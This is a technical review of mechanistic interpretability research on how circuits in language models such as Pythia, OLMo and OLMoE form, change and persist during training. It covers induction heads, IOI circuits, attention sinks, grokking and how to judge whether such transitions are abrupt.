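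The heads behind these two tasks appeared at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Name Movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, but their speed of formation and strength varied more. The year task relies partly on successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Successor heads emerged at about the same time as induction heads, soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the year task right afterward.

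Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary heads can form limits how quickly a model learns the task. However, they did not search for circuits in the two largest models, so this explanation is untested there. The models were also trained on the same data, which may partly explain their shared timing.

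After the tasks were learned, performance mostly held steady, but the heads in the circuit changed. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Name Movers are scored by what they would write if they attended fully to a name, so head 4.6 had stopped copying names rather than merely begun to attend elsewhere. Someone who studied only the final model would have no reason to suspect that this head had ever belonged to the circuit.

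The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost its role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. Self-repair may help keep performance stable during such changes, but the study did not test how one head takes over from another.

Across all four tasks, circuits in larger models tended to contain more components and to change less between checkpoints. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training, but with many fluctuations. Some of this variation is probably noise from the circuit search. The change in head 4.6's behavior is stronger evidence of real change.

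### Measuring the algorithm instead of the heads

To find out whether the model still solved IOI in the same way after such swaps, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from heads of the expected type. If $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on a step, measured by path patching, the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{expected type}} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

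They calculated it for three steps:

- the direct effect of Name Movers and copy-suppression heads on the logits
- the effect of S-Inhibition heads on the Name Movers
- the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-Inhibition heads

Suppose two Name Movers have effects of 1.2 and 0.4, out of a total of 2.0 for all heads. Later the first drops to 0.1 and a new Name Mover contributes 1.1, while everything else stays the same. Name Movers account for 80 percent of the total effect both times, although most of it now comes from a different head.

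In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the logits. No share shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the broad plan of the IOI circuit survives changes in its heads, but the measure has limits. It starts only once all the head types are present, so it can't detect a different method earlier in training, such as whatever made Pythia 160M prefer the wrong name. The test for the third step is also lenient, because a head counts as an induction or duplicate-token head if it scores above average and passes a manual check of its attention. The S-Inhibition heads could also come to rely more on the repeated name and less on its position without their share changing.

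The study covers a single model family and simple tasks that small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

### Induction heads in three larger models

Xu followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at eight to ten checkpoints each. A head counted if its induction selectivity, the attention on its target relative to other positions, was at least 50. Tracing the final heads backward made the circuit look settled early, while comparing fresh searches did not:

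| Model | Two thirds of final heads found by | Share of training | All final heads found by | Jaccard, first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 2.0% | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 0.3% | 3,048 billion (the end) | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 41 billion | 0.8% | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

These circuits end with only three or four heads, so one head changes the percentages a lot. In Pythia, three early heads dropped out and the final circuit has three. An overlap of 0.33 then implies that two early heads stayed and one joined later, so two of the six heads across the early and final circuits are shared. By the same reasoning, two heads stayed in OLMoE, three left and two joined, so two of seven are shared. This is still far more overlap than chance would produce. Random sets of five and three heads from Pythia's 128 would share about 0.1 heads on average.

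No head dropped out in OLMo, so its low overlap of 0.33 reflects the circuit's growth from one head to three. Xu places OLMo's first circuit at about 10 billion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with that overlap. Two of the three final heads had already qualified by then, so the overlap would be at least 0.67 if none dropped out. The reported 0.33 fits the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens better.

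The changes in Pythia and OLMoE were too large to be explained by heads near the cutoff moving slightly across it. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Another OLMoE head rose from 25 to 165, and one in Pythia rose from below the cutoff to 113. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30 to 100.

### What happens to a head that leaves

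A head that loses its induction pattern may still matter for induction. Xu tested this with zero ablation, measuring accuracy on random sequences in which a pair of tokens appears once and its first token then appears again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. A dash means Xu reported no figure.

| Heads removed | At the first circuit | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
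| Pythia: the heads that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: the final circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: the heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: head 6.1 alone | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: head 10.2 alone | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: the heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

All of Pythia's dropouts turned into attention sinks, and by the end of training, removing them hurt performance no more than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, head 10.2 also became a sink and stopped mattering, but head 6.1 became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still hurt performance. Xu concludes that a head's new role determines whether it still contributes. Heads that become sinks stop contributing, while those that become duplicate-token heads move to another part of the same circuit.

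The evidence is stronger for the first half of this conclusion. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and the study reports removing only one of them individually. The comparison within OLMoE therefore rests on one head of each kind. The head that became a sink also started out much weaker, with a selectivity of 59 against 156, and nobody measured how much it mattered on its own at that point.

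It is also unclear how a duplicate-token head helps. Xu describes finding the earlier copy as a step in induction, but in the standard two-head circuit no head has to attend to that copy, because the previous-token head has already marked the token after it. Removing head 6.1 shows that the model uses the head's output for the task, but showing which later heads read that output would require path patching.

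The ablation results suggest that the induction ability weakened as its heads changed, although Xu describes it as stable. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so accuracy must have been at least that high when the circuits first formed. By the end of training it was only 4 to 5 percent, so it at least halved on this test. The ability may have declined less on ordinary text, which the study did not test at each checkpoint.

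Each model also comes from a single training run. In an earlier experiment, Xu trained a much smaller model six times from different random starting weights, and the runs did not all use the same heads for a task. Which heads left or joined here therefore probably depends on the run. The turnover itself is a safer finding, since two of the three models lost strong heads.

### Where and when attention sinks form

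Unlike induction heads, heads that became attention sinks remained sinks at every later checkpoint in all three models. Xu counted a head as a sink if it attended most strongly to the first token.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| First sinks | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| Layers of the first sinks | 6–8 and 10–14 | 3–5 | 7–10 and 12–13 |
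| First sink in layer 2 | never | 264 billion | 2,516 billion |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

All three models have 16 layers, numbered from 0. Sinks started in the middle layers, not at the bottom, and reached layer 2 much later or not at all, although OLMo's first sinks were in layers rather low to count as middle. One passage in the paper dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, but the head counts show none through 52 billion.

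No head in layer 0 or 1 became a sink at any checkpoint. Xu calls this a property of the architecture, and suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several positions. There may be a simpler reason for layer 0. These models encode the distance between tokens but not their absolute positions, so a head in layer 0 has no direct way to tell which token is first. That doesn't explain layer 1, where the output of layer 0 could already mark the first position. The absence of such sinks in three models also doesn't prove that the architecture prevents them.

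According to Xu, sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, measured in training tokens. This figure compares the first three induction heads with the point where half of all heads are sinks. First appearances show a clear delay only in OLMo, where induction heads appear at 23 billion tokens and there are no sinks until after 52 billion. In Pythia and OLMoE, the first sinks appear at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, and for OLMoE that is the earliest checkpoint available. It is safer to say that sinks keep spreading long after the induction circuit has formed.

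The share of sinks grew gradually in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo it rose from 7 to 70 percent between two neighboring checkpoints. Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, reasoning that both models trained on the DCLM dataset. However, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) treats Dolma as the training data of OLMo 1B. If that is right for the version Xu studied, the different data may explain the result just as well.

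### How far the idea of a stable algorithm holds

Both studies are consistent with the algorithm staying the same while the heads that carry it out change. For IOI in Pythia, the path-based shares support this directly. For induction, Xu tracked attention patterns and removed heads, but did not test whether the connections between the heads stayed the same. If a head really moved from copying to finding duplicates, the division of work inside the circuit changed, and whether the algorithm also changed depends on how "algorithm" is defined.

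A third study, *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), found turnover in how OLMo-7B recalled 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. It compared about 40 checkpoints, taken between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, with the final model at 2.7 trillion. At each checkpoint, the researchers traced which heads contributed to each predicted token. The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024.

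Heads that contributed across whole sentences kept that general role from one checkpoint to the next 95 percent of the time, while heads that contributed only to the answers for particular facts kept theirs 48 percent of the time. At 838 billion tokens, the overlap between these answer-specific heads and those of the final model was only 0.2, although the model had been answering most of the questions correctly for hundreds of billions of tokens.

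The low figure for answer-specific heads probably overstates the turnover. A single fact can decide whether a head falls into that category, so small changes could move heads in and out of it. Hakimi and colleagues also measured contributions without removing any heads, so a head that left the category may have become unimportant or taken on a broader role. Their results still suggest that turnover isn't limited to copying tasks and varies a lot with the kind of head.

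None of these studies shows why a head leaves a circuit. Head 11.0 in Pythia 160M may have taken over because 5.9 was fading, or 5.9 may have faded because 11.0 had made it redundant. Both explanations would produce the same curves, so researchers would have to intervene during training to tell them apart, for example by freezing 5.9 before it declines and checking whether 11.0 still takes on the role. Repeated runs with different starting weights would show whether some heads are more likely to be replaced than others.

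### Following features instead of heads

A crosscoder follows what the model represents, whichever heads produce it. It is a small network trained on the activations of several checkpoints at once, and it learns one shared list of features for all of them. A feature is a pattern of activity that occurs on only some inputs and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "plural noun". If $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

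$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_c$$

The first equation combines the activations from all checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths $f$, with negative values set to zero. The second uses that list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activation. The training loss penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many features. Because each checkpoint has its own decoding matrix, a feature can remain the same feature even if the model later stores it in a different direction.

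Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models, including Pythia 1B, and tested subject-verb agreement. For each feature $i$ they estimated the effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$ of setting it to zero on the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated how that effect was divided among the checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

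A value of 1 means that the feature mattered at only one of the checkpoints. A tiny effect at a single checkpoint would also give a value of 1, so they analyzed only the features with the largest effects. These are three of the features in Pythia 1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
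| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, the model came to rely less on particular word pieces and more on grammatical categories. Its accuracy rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 percent at 4 billion, then leveled off, but new features continued to gain influence.

For subject-verb agreement, many of the features behind the answer changed, which complicates the idea that only the heads change. If new heads had simply taken over the old work, those features should have stayed much the same. Still, a model could check whether a subject is plural in the same general way while using better features. The crosscoders covered one layer and do not show which heads or MLPs wrote each feature, so they can't be used to determine whether the circuit itself was reorganized. The effects are also gradient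 estimates, and the feature descriptions depend on human judgment.

### Circuits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on narrower data. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B's 72-head circuit for tracking objects in boxes still worked after fine-tuning on arithmetic, though the circuit gained more heads. In the chat model Vicuna, the original 72 heads recovered 97 percent of the full model's accuracy.

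They also investigated why the two arithmetic versions had an accuracy of 82 percent on the task, compared with 66 percent for the original. They ran the same prompt through both models and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the original to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the heads that pass along the object's position also helped, but less.

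This could work only if the original model could use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, so fine-tuning must have largely preserved how the model encodes this information. But the copied heads came from the larger circuits found after fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from heads that had joined the circuit rather than from improvements in the original 72.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, they mapped which heads mattered for conjugating verbs in different languages, then measured how similar the maps were across languages. Instruction tuning changed this similarity only modestly, and in no consistent direction. During the pre-training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, the similarity tended to rise between steps 1,000 and 300,000.

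These results are weaker evidence that the heads stay the same. The measure compares languages within one model, so it would not change if instruction tuning moved the circuit to the same new heads in every language. A more direct test would compare each head's effect in a single language before and after tuning.

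## Does a sudden jump in a curve mean the circuit formed suddenly?

A jump in a score between two checkpoints shows that something changed, but not how fast. The choice of score, the axes of the plot and the gaps between checkpoints can make gradual growth look abrupt, and averaging can hide a real jump. Here, a circuit's formation means the growth of its heads' causal effect. Most published curves instead plot behavior, such as accuracy, which can change at a different speed.

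### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden gains in language models come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

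For answers of five tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, but accuracy stays low for a while and then climbs steeply. A small test set exaggerates the effect. With 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 3 percent will score zero more often than not.

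Schaeffer and colleagues compared GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic, but the same calculation applies when the horizontal axis shows training steps. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the gains looked smooth. They also looked at the sudden gains that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92 percent of these appeared under one of two scores, either exact match or whether the right option in a multiple-choice question got the highest probability.

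Induction and IOI answers are only one token long, but researchers often count an answer as correct only if that token has a higher logit than the alternatives. Suppose the mean logit difference on IOI rises steadily from −2 to 2, and individual prompts vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accuracy then rises from 16 to 84 percent while the mean moves from −0.2 to 0.2, a tenth of its full rise.

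Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review the replies to this argument. Counting wrong tokens can be too lenient, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Some of the smooth curves also used a logarithmic vertical axis, which can make a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. In other experiments, jumps remained even with continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct choice.

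*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a sudden jump during training even on a continuous score, the probability of the correct next token. In Pythia models, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints. But a continuous score can still make a steady change look sudden. If the log-odds of the correct token rise steadily from −6 to 6, its probability goes from 12 to 88 percent in the middle third of that time and changes much less before and after.

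The paper's patching experiment is better evidence that the attention patterns themselves had changed. It copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. But it compares only two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, and the patterns may have grown gradually between them.

### Time axes and averages

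Suppose a head's effect grows at a constant rate from step 0 to step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the last quarter of the axis covers steps 1,000 to 10,000, which contain 90 percent of the growth, so the curve looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply.

A linear axis can also make early changes look sudden. Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, a rise from step 1,000 to step 3,000 takes up 1.4 percent of the width and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same rise takes up about 9 percent. Stating how many updates or tokens the rise took gives its length regardless of the axis.

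Averaging across training runs can make sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on. Their average rises in a nearly straight line up to step 10,000, although no single run scores 0.5. Plotting the runs separately, or aligning them at the step where each one jumps, would reveal the jumps.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across model sizes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data, using hundreds of random seeds to vary the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share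 of successful runs rose more gradually. The two groups were still visible when performance was scored with a continuous measure of loss, so the difference between them was real. But a curve drawn from one run per size could look smooth or abrupt, depending on the seeds.

Averaging over different parts of a task can also hide jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each determined by three of 16 input bits. The model learned them in sudden steps, and in one of these steps, two heads together learned to attend to the three relevant inputs. If there were thousands of such steps at different times, the total loss would look smooth. When the researchers raised the attention scores for the correct inputs from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that in this task, the long delay before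 learning came from having to find the right attention pattern.

### One checkpoint in the window

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 fall at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so only one lies inside that window. The table shows what these checkpoints would record for three invented heads, as a percentage of each head's final effect:

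| Checkpoint | Instant jump at 3 billion tokens | Steady rise from 2.2 to 4.1 billion | Steady rise from 2.5 to 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Step 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two heads look identical, although the second took about 900 updates to develop. The data show only that each formed between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The third head formed between 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

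The date of formation should therefore be an interval, from the last checkpoint where the measure is still clearly low (say, below 10 percent of its final value) to the first where it is above 90 percent. The rise took at most this long, provided the measure did not fall again in between. A single date should come with this interval, including when it is the midpoint between two checkpoints, which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* uses.

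That paper also finds the first successful checkpoint by binary search, which works only if the model never loses an ability after gaining it. The paper confirms this for its own tasks, but it does not hold in general. On the "Tokyo" prompt that Okada and colleagues used, Pythia-70M gained the right answer, lost it and later regained it. A binary search could have picked the checkpoint where the model regained the answer instead of the one where it first gained it.

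The interval also depends on which checkpoints a study uses. Xu skipped Pythia 1B's checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so the interval for that model's induction heads is wider than necessary. The jump in attention sinks that Xu found in OLMo 1B falls in a gap of 147 billion tokens between checkpoints, about half the number of tokens used to train Pythia.

Sometimes the start of the interval is missing. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", before about 100 million tokens of training. They could not date this change for OLMo 3 because its developers had not released early enough checkpoints.

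Statistical methods for finding change points do not solve this problem. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two of them to one model's preference for grammatical sentences during a 30,800-step training run. On one set of sentences, the first method put the change at step 28,000 and the second at step 9,750. The first method always returns a checkpoint, even if nothing jumped. It picks the one where the average after it differs most from the average before it. If the readings rise in a straight line, that difference is the same at every checkpoint, so noise determines which one the method picks.

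### Grokking and a circuit that grew unseen

The best-known case of gradual growth behind a sudden jump comes from grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model trained on 30 percent of all possible pairs. It soon answered these perfectly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

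The researchers worked out how the finished model did the addition. It represents a number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$ on a circle, where $k$ is a whole number, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the angles of the two numbers with identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The logit for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$ over five values of $k$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With only one value of $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The same answer gets −0.99 for $k = 35$, so its weighted sum is clearly lower than the right answer's.

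Nanda and colleagues then built two measures from these five frequencies and applied them to earlier stages of training:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits and removes the rest. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else, and the researchers measured it on the training pairs. It rises as the model comes to rely on the circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

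For the first 1,400 passes, the model mainly memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the model lost its memorized solution. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, probably drove this change, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the models did not grok.

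This shows that a circuit can grow for thousands of updates before it shows up in test accuracy. But the evidence depends on hindsight, because nobody could have chosen the five frequencies before the model had settled on them. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues say their measures could not predict when the jump would happen.

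Later work has explained more of the timing. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others described grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that is more efficient under weight decay. From this, they correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a model that has generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on too little data. Liu and others showed that changing the size of the initial weights can produce or prevent grokking. They also found grokking outside algorithmic tasks.

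Grokking is an imperfect analogy for the formation of induction heads because it happens after the training loss has flattened, whereas induction heads form while the loss is still falling. The slow hidden growth in Nanda's model therefore doesn't show that induction heads also grow slowly before they become visible.

### A measure that needs no task score

Restricted loss and pattern scores both require researchers to know what they are looking for. The refined local learning coefficient uses only the model's ordinary loss to estimate how precisely one head's weights must be set to keep that loss low.

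Take all the ways to change a head's weights slightly that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$, and call their volume $V(\epsilon)$. The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly this volume shrinks when the allowance is halved:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

If the loss rises with the square of the change in each of ten independent directions, each direction adds one half to $\lambda$, for a total of 5. Directions that do not affect the loss add nothing. A head with a high $\lambda$ therefore needs more precise weights, and in that sense holds more information.

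Nobody can measure this volume directly in a transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by moving the head's weights around their current values $w^*$, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Each small move follows the gradient of the loss, plus random noise and a pull back toward $w^*$. They average the loss $\ell$ over the weights $w$ visited on the way:

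$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss constrains the moves.

The researchers applied the method to a two-layer model without MLPs. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged during training. An algorithm that grouped the heads only by the shape of their curves produced groups that matched the types the researchers had identified separately, such as previous-token and induction heads. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with low values, while heads that had memorized many common word combinations ended with high ones.

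The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient when it was estimated on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Ablating that head did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which supports this difference.

The coefficient can show that a head is changing before anyone knows what the head does, but it is less useful for judging how sudden the change is. The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers trust the order of the heads' values more than the values themselves, so a steep curve is weak evidence of a sudden change. Like other curves, this one also has gaps between checkpoints.

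### How much the timing varies between runs

Most studies of circuit formation follow one training run per model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more Pythia models, bringing each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters to ten runs. The runs differ in both their initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

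On average, the runs developed alike. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 at every size, and only two runs, both with 410 million parameters, were unusual. The runs differed more in their answers to individual questions. Agreement between two runs of the same size, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.7 around step 1,000 and about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward.

Previous-token heads also appear at similar times across runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked the strongest previous-token attention in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. It emerged around step 1,000 in every run, slightly earlier in larger models. The layer varied more; in the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

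Trott's curves from the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, but this doesn't show that their timing matched precisely, because any two curves that start low, rise around the same time and stay high will correlate strongly. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so two curves that rise 400 steps apart could look the same. The study measured only attention, not whether the heads affected the output.

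*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* found much more variation in the same family of models. One of its tasks was continuing a repeated sequence, which runs learned at widely different steps and some of the smaller models never learned. The two findings are compatible because this paper tested each ability on a single prompt and counted only the top answer. A small difference between two runs can change which token ranks first while barely changing an average over many sentences.

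Experiments with smaller models suggest that timing varies only moderately across seeds when the measure is stable. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training setups with three seeds each and found that the onset of induction heads varied little within each setup. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports on grokking in ten setups, each trained with five seeds. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8 percent of the mean, but it rose to 18 percent in a setup that barely grokked.

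Seeds can also change the stages a model goes through. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked how groups of tokens separated during training, based on how the model's heads responded to them. One group went through a distinct stage in only two of the four runs.

### What would show that a transition is abrupt

To call a circuit's formation abrupt, researchers would need several checkpoints during the rise to measure how long it lasted. They should track the heads' effects on the raw logit difference in individual runs and compare the rise's duration with something else in the same run, such as how long another circuit took to form. A sudden step should also fit the measurements better than a steady rise.

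A real jump in the circuit's effect does not necessarily mean that its parts also appeared suddenly. Singh and colleagues showed that parts which are learned smoothly on their own can produce a sudden drop in loss when they depend on each other. Tracking the parts separately would help show how each one formed.

Closely spaced checkpoints are feasible, at least for small models. Dahiya and Blondin used a copy of Pythia 160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps. At that spacing, the hypothetical head that took 900 updates to develop would have about 18 readings during its rise, while the head that jumped instantly would have none.

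## What does a single checkpoint fail to show?

The finished Pythia 160M picks the right name on almost every IOI prompt. At training step 2,000, it preferred the right name on only 32 percent of them, worse than guessing between the two names. Dahiya and Blondin investigated this low point and found a mechanism they would have missed by studying only the finished model.

Accuracy starts near 50 percent, falls, and then climbs to nearly 100 percent. Pythia 410M reaches a low of 29 percent at step 2,000, and Pythia 1B reaches a low of 36 percent at step 1,000. The loss curve does not show this drop. On a fixed sample of ordinary text, the loss of Pythia 160M fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so the model was improving overall while it got worse at this task.

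The preference was only relative, since the model's top prediction at the low point was neither name on 98.7 percent of prompts.

### A patch that reverses its effect

Dahiya and Blondin also ran their patch at S2, the second mention of the repeated name, at the low point. As in the finished model, they used either the stream from a matched prompt or random vectors. They put random vectors at three other positions as well. The table shows how much each replacement changed the logit difference in Pythia 160M:

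| Position and replacement | Low point (step 2,000) | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| S2, from a matched prompt | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| S2, random | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| S1, random | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| IO, random | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Token after S1, random | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the effect at S2 changes sign. The model relies on that position to produce the right answer at the end of training, but it performs better without it at the low point.

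The random vectors again have nearly the same effect as the matched patch, so the improvement at the low point must come from removing the information at S2, not from adding a new name that competes with the repeated one. The experiment does not show which part of that information mattered, because it replaced all of it at once, including the name's identity and the fact that the name was repeated.

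The reversal partly reflects the behavior itself. Without usable information at S2, the prompt effectively mentions each name once, so little in it favors either name. The patched scores are close to zero, at about 0.2 at the low point and −0.3 at the end. A patch that brings every score close to zero must raise negative scores and lower positive ones. The patch mainly shows where in the prompt the preference comes from, and other experiments are needed to show which heads produce it.

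### The heads that copied the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin found these heads by replacing the output of each head in turn at the low point. A head passed if replacing its output made the correct name more likely and increased the correct name's lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In Pythia 160M, 21 of 144 heads passed. Dahiya and Blondin then kept the list unchanged and tested the whole group on new prompts.

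The replacement for each head was its average output over prompts in which no name occurs twice. An average over many names does not favor any particular one, whereas the output from a single prompt could have introduced a competing name. The prompts for the averages shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts.

Replacing the group raised the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia 160M, 0.29 in Pythia 410M and 0.38 in Pythia 1B, so these heads had been pushing the output toward the wrong name. To test whether similar groups would have the same effect, the researchers assembled 200 groups of other heads from the same layers, matched on where they attend and how strongly they write. On a separate set of prompts, the selected heads in Pythia 160M had an effect of 1.09, while none of the 200 groups exceeded 0.06.

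A name-swap test showed that these heads were copying names from S1, the first mention of the repeated name. The test kept the prompt the same and replaced only the values the heads read at S1 with values from a prompt that had a different name there. In Pythia 160M, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26. Heads that merely reacted to the repetition would not have raised the substituted name's logit.

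This suggests that the low point occurs because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, which gives a model that copies names from the context more opportunities to copy "John". In Pythia 160M, two mentions together raised a name's logit by 1.05 less than the sum of their separate effects, whereas a special boost for matching names should have made them raise it by more than that sum.

### A head that learned its role later

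In the finished Pythia 160M, the head that contributes most to the right answer is 8.9 (layer 8, head 9), the one described earlier that lowers the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin traced its attention from the last position to S2 and its direct effect back through training:

| Step | Attention to S2 | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
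| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The attention appeared between two consecutive checkpoints, while the direct effect kept growing long afterward. At the end of training, replacing the head's output with an average lowers the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still gives the right name the higher logit on 78 percent of prompts, so other heads must contribute too.

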